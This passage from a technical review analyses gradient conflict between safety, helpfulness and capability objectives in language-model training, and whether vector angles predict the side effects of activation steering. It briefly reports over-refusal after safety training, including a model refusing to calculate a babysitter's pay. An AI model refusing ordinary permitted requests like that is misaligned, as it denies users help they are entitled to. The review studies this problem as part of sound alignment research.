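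| Quarter with the least gradient conflict | 60.5 | 94.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads recovers 21 points of capability compared with training them all, and choosing heads by the combined score adds another 3.5.

Cai and colleagues argue that the angle alone is not enough, because its correlation with the capability lost per point of safety gained ranged from −0.13 to 0.96 across models and measures of capability. The combined score's correlation ranged from 0.73 to 1.00. But each correlation uses only four groups of heads, and the angle did about as well as the combined score for choosing which quarter of the heads to train. Capability was 73.8 with the angle and 73.3 with the combined score in Qwen, and 33.1 and 32.5 in Mistral.

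### Why conflict grows near the frontier

The gradients of two objectives can come to oppose each other even if their reward directions agree. At a point on the Pareto frontier, no small step improves both objectives. If neither gradient is zero there, the two must point in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise a step between them would improve both.

Suppose two reward directions w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Let δ be the total change that training has made, and let each objective include a penalty on large changes:

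Jᵢ = wᵢ·δ − ½|δ|²

The gradient of Jᵢ is wᵢ − δ, so the first objective is maximized at δ = w₁ and the second at δ = w₂. The frontier is the line segment between these points. Training on the sum of the objectives moves δ from zero toward its midpoint.

| Distance covered | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.26 |
| 50% | −0.14 |
| 75% | −0.68 |
| 100% | −1 |

The reward directions stay 60 degrees apart throughout. The objectives conflict late in training because the total amount of change is limited, so further gains on one come at the expense of the other, as in Young's frontier. A negative gradient cosine near the end of training is therefore only weak evidence that two criteria conflict inside the model, while a negative cosine at the start is stronger evidence.

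In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied control tasks that did not involve language models. They found that objectives often agreed early in training, while the system learned basic skills, and conflicted more often as it approached the Pareto frontier. In a simulated humanoid robot and a building-control task with nine objectives, the share of steps with a negative cosine between pairs of objectives often settled between 30 and 55 per cent.

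This share is a poor measure of how strong the conflict is. If two gradients were perpendicular on average, noise alone would make their cosine negative on about half of the steps. The average cosine would be more informative, though with nine objectives it can't fall below −1/8, because nine vectors can't all be directly opposite one another.

Fang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3 4B for helpfulness and safety. The average gradient cosine was positive for most of training. Two of their four training variants had no conflicts, and the other two, which reached higher rewards, had them only late in training.

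### Inferring agreement without angles

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems, rewarding each copy for accuracy, clarity or conciseness alone. They measured the KL divergence between the copies' outputs. The accuracy and clarity copies stayed close together, while the conciseness copy moved steadily away from both. Lu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and clarity reinforce each other and that conciseness is "orthogonal" to them.

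A KL divergence mixes the angle between two changes with their sizes. The accuracy and clarity copies could be close together simply because neither moved far from the original model. For small changes, the angle can be recovered from three divergences. If K₁ and K₂ are the copies' divergences from the original model and K₁₂ is the divergence between them, then

cos θ ≈ (K₁ + K₂ − K₁₂) / (2√(K₁K₂))

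When K₁ = K₂ = 1, the changes are identical if K₁₂ is 0, perpendicular if it is 2, and opposite if it is 4. The divergence can grow at any angle between the changes, unless they are equal in size and the angle is zero.

The clarity reward also measures only a small part of coherence, because it checks for signs of explicit steps, such as "first" and "second". The relation between the objectives depends on the model. In Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy.

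Lu and colleagues' training method raises an objective's weight when its gradient has a large dot product with the sum of all the gradients, so an objective gains weight if it helps the others or has a large gradient. With one common training algorithm, the method gave an average accuracy of 83.6 per cent with 650 tokens per response, compared with 83.0 per cent and 861 tokens for equal fixed weights. Clarity rose from 0.96 to 0.98.

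### Protecting the chosen weights

Developers often want to favour one objective without abandoning the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called RACO. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀, and searches within a distance c|g₀| of it for the update that most improves whichever objective would gain least. The correction added to g₀ is also a weighted mixture of the gradients.

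Without a limit, this correction can override the developer's choice of weights. Suppose the chosen weights are 0.8 for summary quality and 0.2 for conciseness, and the correction has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. RACO clips each correction weight to at most the chosen weight, which leaves 0.1 and 0.2. Conciseness still gets more of the correction, but the ratio falls from 9:1 to 2:1.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, using human judgements of quality that combine coherence, accuracy and coverage. In 60 per cent of the summary pairs, the better summary was longer, so quality and conciseness conflicted. Under the simplified model used earlier for preference vectors, agreement on the other 40 per cent gives a gradient cosine of −0.2. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved both objectives in Llama 3.1 8B, while the two comparison methods improved only quality.

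For helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge model compared RACO's responses with those of the same two methods in four models. RACO won 47 to 71 per cent of the comparisons when the objectives had equal weights, and 53 to 77 per cent when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. It sometimes lost when harmlessness had most of the weight, because it traded a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness and the judge prioritized harmlessness.

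The convergence proof doesn't explain these gains. It shows that RACO approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, but ordinary training on the weighted loss approaches such points too. Any advantage must come from reaching a different one of these points, or from making better progress before training stops.

### Balancing gradients that agree

Projection does nothing when two gradients agree, even if one is so long that it dominates the sum. Fang and colleagues' method, ORPG, rebalances agreeing gradients by taking the square root of their lengths, so a helpfulness gradient 100 times as long as the safety gradient becomes only 10 times as long. ORPG then mixes the rebalanced sum with the original one, giving the rebalanced sum more weight when the cosine between the gradients is higher, and scales the result to the length of the original sum. When the gradients conflict,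 ORPG uses symmetric projection if the objectives are equally important and one-sided projection if one has priority.

In the helpfulness and safety experiment, ORPG scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, while the best competing scores were 5.17 and 6.46. Removing ORPG's components one at a time shows where the gain came from.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
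| Full method | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Without projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Without rebalancing | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Without either | 5.193 | 6.695 |

Projection adds only 0.03 and 0.05 points to the version with rebalancing, which makes sense because ORPG used projection on an average of 6.5 per cent of steps. In this experiment, imbalance between agreeing gradients was a bigger problem than conflict.

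Fang and colleagues also trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly with shorter responses, giving correctness priority. ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over the original model, to 66.7 per cent, and shortened responses by 19 per cent. The competing methods shortened responses much more but reduced accuracy to about 60 per cent.

### Protecting general capabilities

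Projection can also protect several capabilities at once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on small datasets for different general capabilities and find perpendicular unit vectors that span them. If these vectors are the columns of U, their method, OGPSA, replaces the safety gradient g with

g − U(Uᵀg)

The result is perpendicular to every capability gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the corresponding losses. Sun and colleagues recompute U periodically because the gradients change during training.

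OGPSA was tested in training that first taught models to imitate safe answers and then applied DPO. The average gain across safety and capability benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Because this average combines both kinds of benchmark, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preserving capability.

Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the overlap whether it is harmful or helpful. When the safety and capability objectives reinforce each other, this loses gains in both, as holding capability fixed did in the earlier 60-degree example. Removing only the components that reduce capability would keep those gains.

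The null-space method of Niu and colleagues (NSPO) has a similar aim, but it constrains updates based on how the model processes general tasks. If a layer computes Wx, an update ΔW leaves its output unchanged whenever ΔWx = 0. An update that satisfies this for every input x from general tasks preserves the layer's behaviour on them even when the step is large, whereas a constraint on gradients holds only for small steps. The more dimensions those inputs span, the fewer updates are permitted, and if they span the whole space, the only permitted update is zero.

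### Decorrelating the rewards

Developers can instead change the rewards before computing any gradients. Subtracting a multiple b of one reward from another, as ArmoRM does with verbosity, can remove the correlation between them. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the expected gradient is linear in the reward, so replacing r₁ with r₁ − b r₂ replaces g₁ with g₁ − b g₂.

Like ArmoRM's corrected rows, the new gradients are generally not perpendicular, and the correlation may return as the model's responses change. Decorrelation also changes what the developer is training for. The "decorrelated" coherence reward includes a bonus for safety if coherence and safety scores are negatively correlated, because b is then negative, and a penalty for safety if they are positively correlated.

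### Whether projection removes wanted signal

Projection removes everything in one gradient that opposes the other, whatever the reason. For example, a customer might train a medical model to answer questions about dangerous doses. If the safety examples contain refusals of similar questions, some of what the model needs to learn will conflict with the safety gradient, and projection will remove it.

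SafeGrad's small loss of accuracy doesn't rule this out, because its test tasks (sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics) don't require the model to answer questions that resemble harmful requests. On the mathematics task, accuracy was higher with SafeGrad (66.2 per cent) than without a defence (60.0 per cent).

Cai and colleagues' experiments with PCGrad give more direct evidence of a trade-off. They trained all attention heads for safety, with and without projection against capability gradients, and measured safety gains in points above the original model.

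| Model | Capability, ordinary | Capability, PCGrad | Safety gain, ordinary | Safety gain, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 59.7 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 | 74.1 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.1 | 38.6 | 22.9 | 8.8 |

Llama kept nearly all of its safety gain, but Qwen lost more than a third and Mistral more than half. The improvement in capability may not come entirely from projection. Mistral's MMLU score rose from the original model's 47.0 to 53.1, which suggests that training also included the MMLU gradients.

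Some of the lost safety gain may have come from excessive refusal. After ordinary safety training, one model refused to calculate a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes of work. The safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Testing the same models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would show how much of the lost gain came from excessive refusal.

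## Whether the angle predicts what an intervention does

Reading a direction by computing w·h is different from steering a model along it. At the reward head, a dot product gives the exact effect of steering on the reading. But researchers usually steer at a middle layer, which many nonlinear steps follow, so only experiments can show whether angles measured there predict the results.

### Contributions and effects in reward models

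For the 64 attention and feed-forward parts of Skywork and ArmoRM, Nadaf compared each part's contribution with the effect of changing its output. A part's contribution is the dot product of w with the vector that the part adds at the last token. Nadaf measured the effect by activation patching, which involves running the model on the preferred response, replacing the part's output with its output for the rejected response, and recording how much the score changes. If the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest effects, ranking the parts by contribution and by effect would give similar orders. The table gives the correlations between the two rankings.

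| Criterion | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so none describes a criterion in general. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward part made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.3 points.

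Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, where other parts compensate when a late one changes. This can't explain the result for the last feed-forward part, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it. Replacing that part's output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses.

The way the software lines up the two responses may be the real cause. It copies outputs position by position and apparently stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original values, so patching the last feed-forward part can't change the score. Nadaf doesn't report the responses' lengths. Copying by position also gives many tokens information about an unrelated word, which could explain why patching the first layer did so much damage. The 30.3-point effect is almost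 five times the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set.

The test compares parts of a model, not directions, so it doesn't contradict the rule that a cosine determines the side effect of a step at the head. But it does make a part's contribution to the score a less reliable guide to what happens when you intervene on that part. For instance, Skywork's late layers contribute most to the score on every criterion, but they may not be the best place to change one criterion without affecting another.

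### A straight line that follows from the head

In a separate experiment, Nadaf shifted the last token's hidden state along each of six concept directions. For each concept, Nadaf added α times a unit vector, with six values of α between −2 and 2, and fitted a line to the change in reward. These are the results for Skywork.

| Concept | Cosine with head weights | Slope | Slope / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
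| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The reward changed in nearly straight lines, with a slope always about 2.9 times the cosine. Nadaf takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts as linear directions. But the reward head alone would produce both the straight lines and the constant ratio if Nadaf added the vectors at the last layer. The software adds them there by default, and Nadaf mentions no other choice for this experiment.

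At the last layer, only the normalisation and the head remain. A short step barely changes the length of h, so the normalisation acts almost like division by a constant. The change in reward is then approximately

α × constant × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the added vector and the head weights. This holds for almost any vector, including a random one. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic of the head but adds no independent evidence about how Skywork represents agreement or verbosity. Adding the vectors at a middle layer would be a more informative test, because the ratio of slope to cosine could then differ between concepts.

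In ArmoRM, the cosine predicted the sign of all six slopes, but the ratio varied from about 0.05 to 0.10. Nadaf computed these cosines with the average of the nineteen rows, which only approximates the direction that determines the model's score. Even at the last layer, a cosine predicts the size of an effect only if it is computed with the direction that determines the score.

### Predictions at the output and inside the network

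A stronger test of geometry comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?* They used pairs of inputs that call for different next words, such as a positive and a negative film review, and measured the log odds between the two words. Let Δ be the difference between the hidden states for the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the log odds. Copying only the part of Δ along a unit vector d changes the log odds by about

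(w·d)(d·Δ)

If θ is the angle between w and the average Δ, the largest effect of any single direction, divided by the effect of copying the whole state, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At the last layer, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives 3.3. The formula's predictions, made before any search for the best direction, had a median error that ranged from 2.1 to 5.6 per cent across thirteen language models.

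Copying part of a change can have more effect than copying all of it. Suppose the change is Δ = (1, 0) and the output responds to movement along w = (1, 1). Copying all of Δ has an effect of 1. Copying only its component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the remaining, perpendicular component has an effect of −0.21. A direction chosen for its large effect therefore tilts toward w, and need not represent the concept better than the mean difference does.

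Inside the network, the same theory was less accurate. Its predictions of how far a trained direction's effect would exceed that of copying the whole state had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. At 4,894 of 18,221 locations, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the predicted maximum. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this happened mostly because the intervention changed how much attention later layers paid to different tokens. An angle between two vectors at one layer contains no information about such changes.

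### Which directions steer reliably

A different cosine helps predict whether steering along a direction works at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector for each behaviour is the mean difference in Llama 2 7B Chat's layer 13 activations over 250 pairs. Each pair contains the same question twice, once with an answer that fits the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. The paper measures steering success as the change in the model's relative preference for the fitting answer on 500 other questions.

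The predictor is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. In the earlier example with differences of (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −2), the mean is (2, 0) and the three cosines are 0.95, 0.71 and 0.71, so the average is 0.79. Datasets with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, and both correlations were statistically significant. In the six least steerable datasets, the individual differences pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to the steering vector.

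Separation between the classes was also a significant predictor. This separation is the distance between the two class means along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation within the classes. When the classes overlap heavily along the vector, moving a hidden state from one mean to the other doesn't reliably turn it into an example of the behaviour.

A direction can be well estimated and still describe individual examples poorly. In most of the datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. If each pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.2 with the true direction and the errors are independent, the mean of 250 differences has a cosine of about 0.96 with it. Researchers could measure the angle between two such means precisely and still learn little from it about what happens to any particular response.

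These findings come from one model and single-token answers, so they may not carry over to long responses. They still suggest checking the average agreement within each set of pairs before comparing coherence with safety, and reporting it alongside the angle between the two means.

### Why steering can make text incoherent

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could restore honesty and compassion in models with malicious system prompts without making the text less coherent. They compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. Target steering and mirror steering change only the tokens on the wrong side of a probe's decision boundary. Target steering moves those tokens to a fixed position on the right side, while mirror steering reflects them across the boundary and, at higher strengths, moves them past the reflected position.

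Suppose the boundary is at 0 and two tokens are at 3 and −1 along the honesty direction. Uniform steering with a step of 4 moves them to 7 and 3. Target steering with a target of 3 leaves the first token at 3 and moves the second to 3. A simple reflection also leaves the first token at 3 but moves the second only to 1.

A judge model scored each trait and, separately, coherence, which here covers fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. The table shows the scores out of 100 for Llama 3.3 70B when the methods steered all tokens.

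| Condition | Honesty | Coherence in honesty test | Compassion | Coherence in compassion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods recovered much of the trait. Coherence stayed high partly because Herbster and colleagues chose layers and strengths that kept it at 90 per cent or more of its level with a good prompt. The selective methods had a clear advantage in coherence for compassion but not for honesty.

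The methods differed more on measures other than these scores. Uniform steering lowered results on all three tests of general ability, even at the chosen strengths. In ten-turn conversations, its responses became less coherent in the compassion test and were more repetitive than those of the other methods. At high strengths, it also lengthened compassionate responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Mirror steering preserved general ability best. Target steering reduced general ability in the honesty test on Llama, where ordinary text fell near or below the boundary, so the method changed tokens that needed no correction.

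Steering can make text incoherent even if the steering vector is perpendicular to a coherence direction. One reason is normalisation, which Llama models apply before every attention and feed-forward block and again at the end. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4, 0) and steering adds 12 along the third axis. Its length rises from 5 to 13, so after normalisation the first two coordinates are only 38 per cent as large as they would have been without steering. Any information they carried about grammar or the topic is weaker, although the steering vector has no component along either coordinate.

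Long steps also push hidden states outside the range that later layers were trained on. The damage may grow faster than the step length, as did the loss of helpfulness that Wolf and colleagues measured. Errors can then accumulate because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. Herbster and colleagues did not measure a coherence direction, so their results can't separate these causes from a direct conflict between honesty and coherence.

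### Side effects across 67 behaviours

The most direct evidence on whether cosines predict side effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They estimated mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and recognising harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. They steered with each of these vectors on 96 prompts, at five strengths within a range that kept the text from degenerating. A judge model then scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The side effect on a behaviour is the slope of its score against steering strength.

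Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested combinations had statistically significant side effects, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a smaller control experiment, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. Effects computed separately from two halves of the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

The cosine between two steering vectors predicted side effects poorly. For behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3 4B, 1 per cent in Gemma 3 12B and 19 per cent in Qwen. Whitening raised the figures for the two Gemma models to 22 and 23 per cent but did not help in Qwen. The cosine with a refusal direction did no better as a safety check. Across 26 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was between 0.01 and 0.24, depending on the set-up.

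The angle can mispredict side effects partly because they are not symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent. The cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so in those pairs it must get the sign of one effect wrong.

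This asymmetry doesn't require a nonlinear model. It can arise because a steering vector is a displacement, while a score depends on a readout. Suppose two behaviours have these vectors:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Each steering vector raises its own score by 1. Steering toward A also raises B's score by 0.5, but steering toward B lowers A's score by 0.5. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0, which would suggest no interaction. This mismatch can't happen between two rows of a reward head, because each row serves as both the step and the readout.

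Ong and colleagues used this distinction to make better forecasts. They trained a probe for each behaviour four or five layers after the steering layer. They used ordinary text to fit a matrix W that predicts the hidden state at the later layer from the hidden state at the earlier one. The forecast is (Wv)·r, where v is the steering vector and r is the probe for another behaviour. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the side effects of a new steering vector, measured by average rank correlation.

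| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, v·r | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| With the layers in between, (Wv)·r | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured shift and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast with W got the sign right for 68 to 78 per cent of the effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 are far below the limit, although the team describes side effects as "largely predictable". Replacing Wv with the measured shift in the hidden state helped little, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. The scores also have weaknesses, as one human rater's rankings closely matched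 the judge's on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making steering vectors perpendicular reduces interference but does not eliminate it. Its data contained few examples that were warm without being sycophantic, so even after the correction, steering toward that combination means moving into a region with little data. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing all personality directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, and the method instead separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The layer matters too, since *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two attributes could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

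### A test for coherence and safety

The 67 behaviours don't include general coherence, but a reader with an open model could run a smaller version of the same experiment on coherence, safety and a few other criteria.

1. Build contrastive pairs for each criterion that differ as little as possible on the others. Estimate a direction of length 1 for each criterion at the same layer, and compute the table of cosines.
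2. Set aside new prompts, including ordinary questions, dangerous requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
3. Steer forward and backward along each direction, using the same few step lengths for all of them. Keep the steps short enough that the text stays readable.
4. Score every response on every criterion with judges that played no part in choosing the pairs. Score readability separately from coherence in the HelpSteer sense.
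5. Fit the slope of each score against step length, and divide it by the standard deviation of that score without steering. The result is a table of side effects, with a row for each steered criterion and a column for each measured one.
6. Compare this table with the cosines, leaving out the diagonal. A direction always has a cosine of 1 with itself and usually raises its own score, so including the diagonal would make the match look better than it is.

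Random steps of the same length show how much any step of that size changes the scores. Some should be drawn to match the covariance of real hidden states, because a uniformly random direction lies mostly along axes where hidden states hardly vary and may have an unusually weak effect. If these random steps lower coherence as much as a step toward safety does, the loss comes from disturbing the hidden states rather than from a conflict between coherence and safety.

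Resampling shows how stable both tables are. Drawing the prompts again with replacement gives error bars for the side effects without generating new responses. Resampling the pairs changes the directions, so it requires new steering runs, but even five or ten repetitions would reveal a cosine whose sign is uncertain.

To test whether the tables match better than chance, one can shuffle the names of the criteria in the cosine table and recompute the correlation. With four criteria there are only 24 possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. The test is much more informative with six criteria, which have 720 possible orders.

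Steering toward safety may produce more refusals, which are usually short and clear, so coherence scores could rise even if the model's longer answers get worse. Scoring refusals and answers separately would reveal this. If steering toward safety raises coherence but steering toward coherence lowers safety, the angle between the two steering vectors can't predict both effects. The better forecast to test is then the dot product of each vector with the other criterion's probe.
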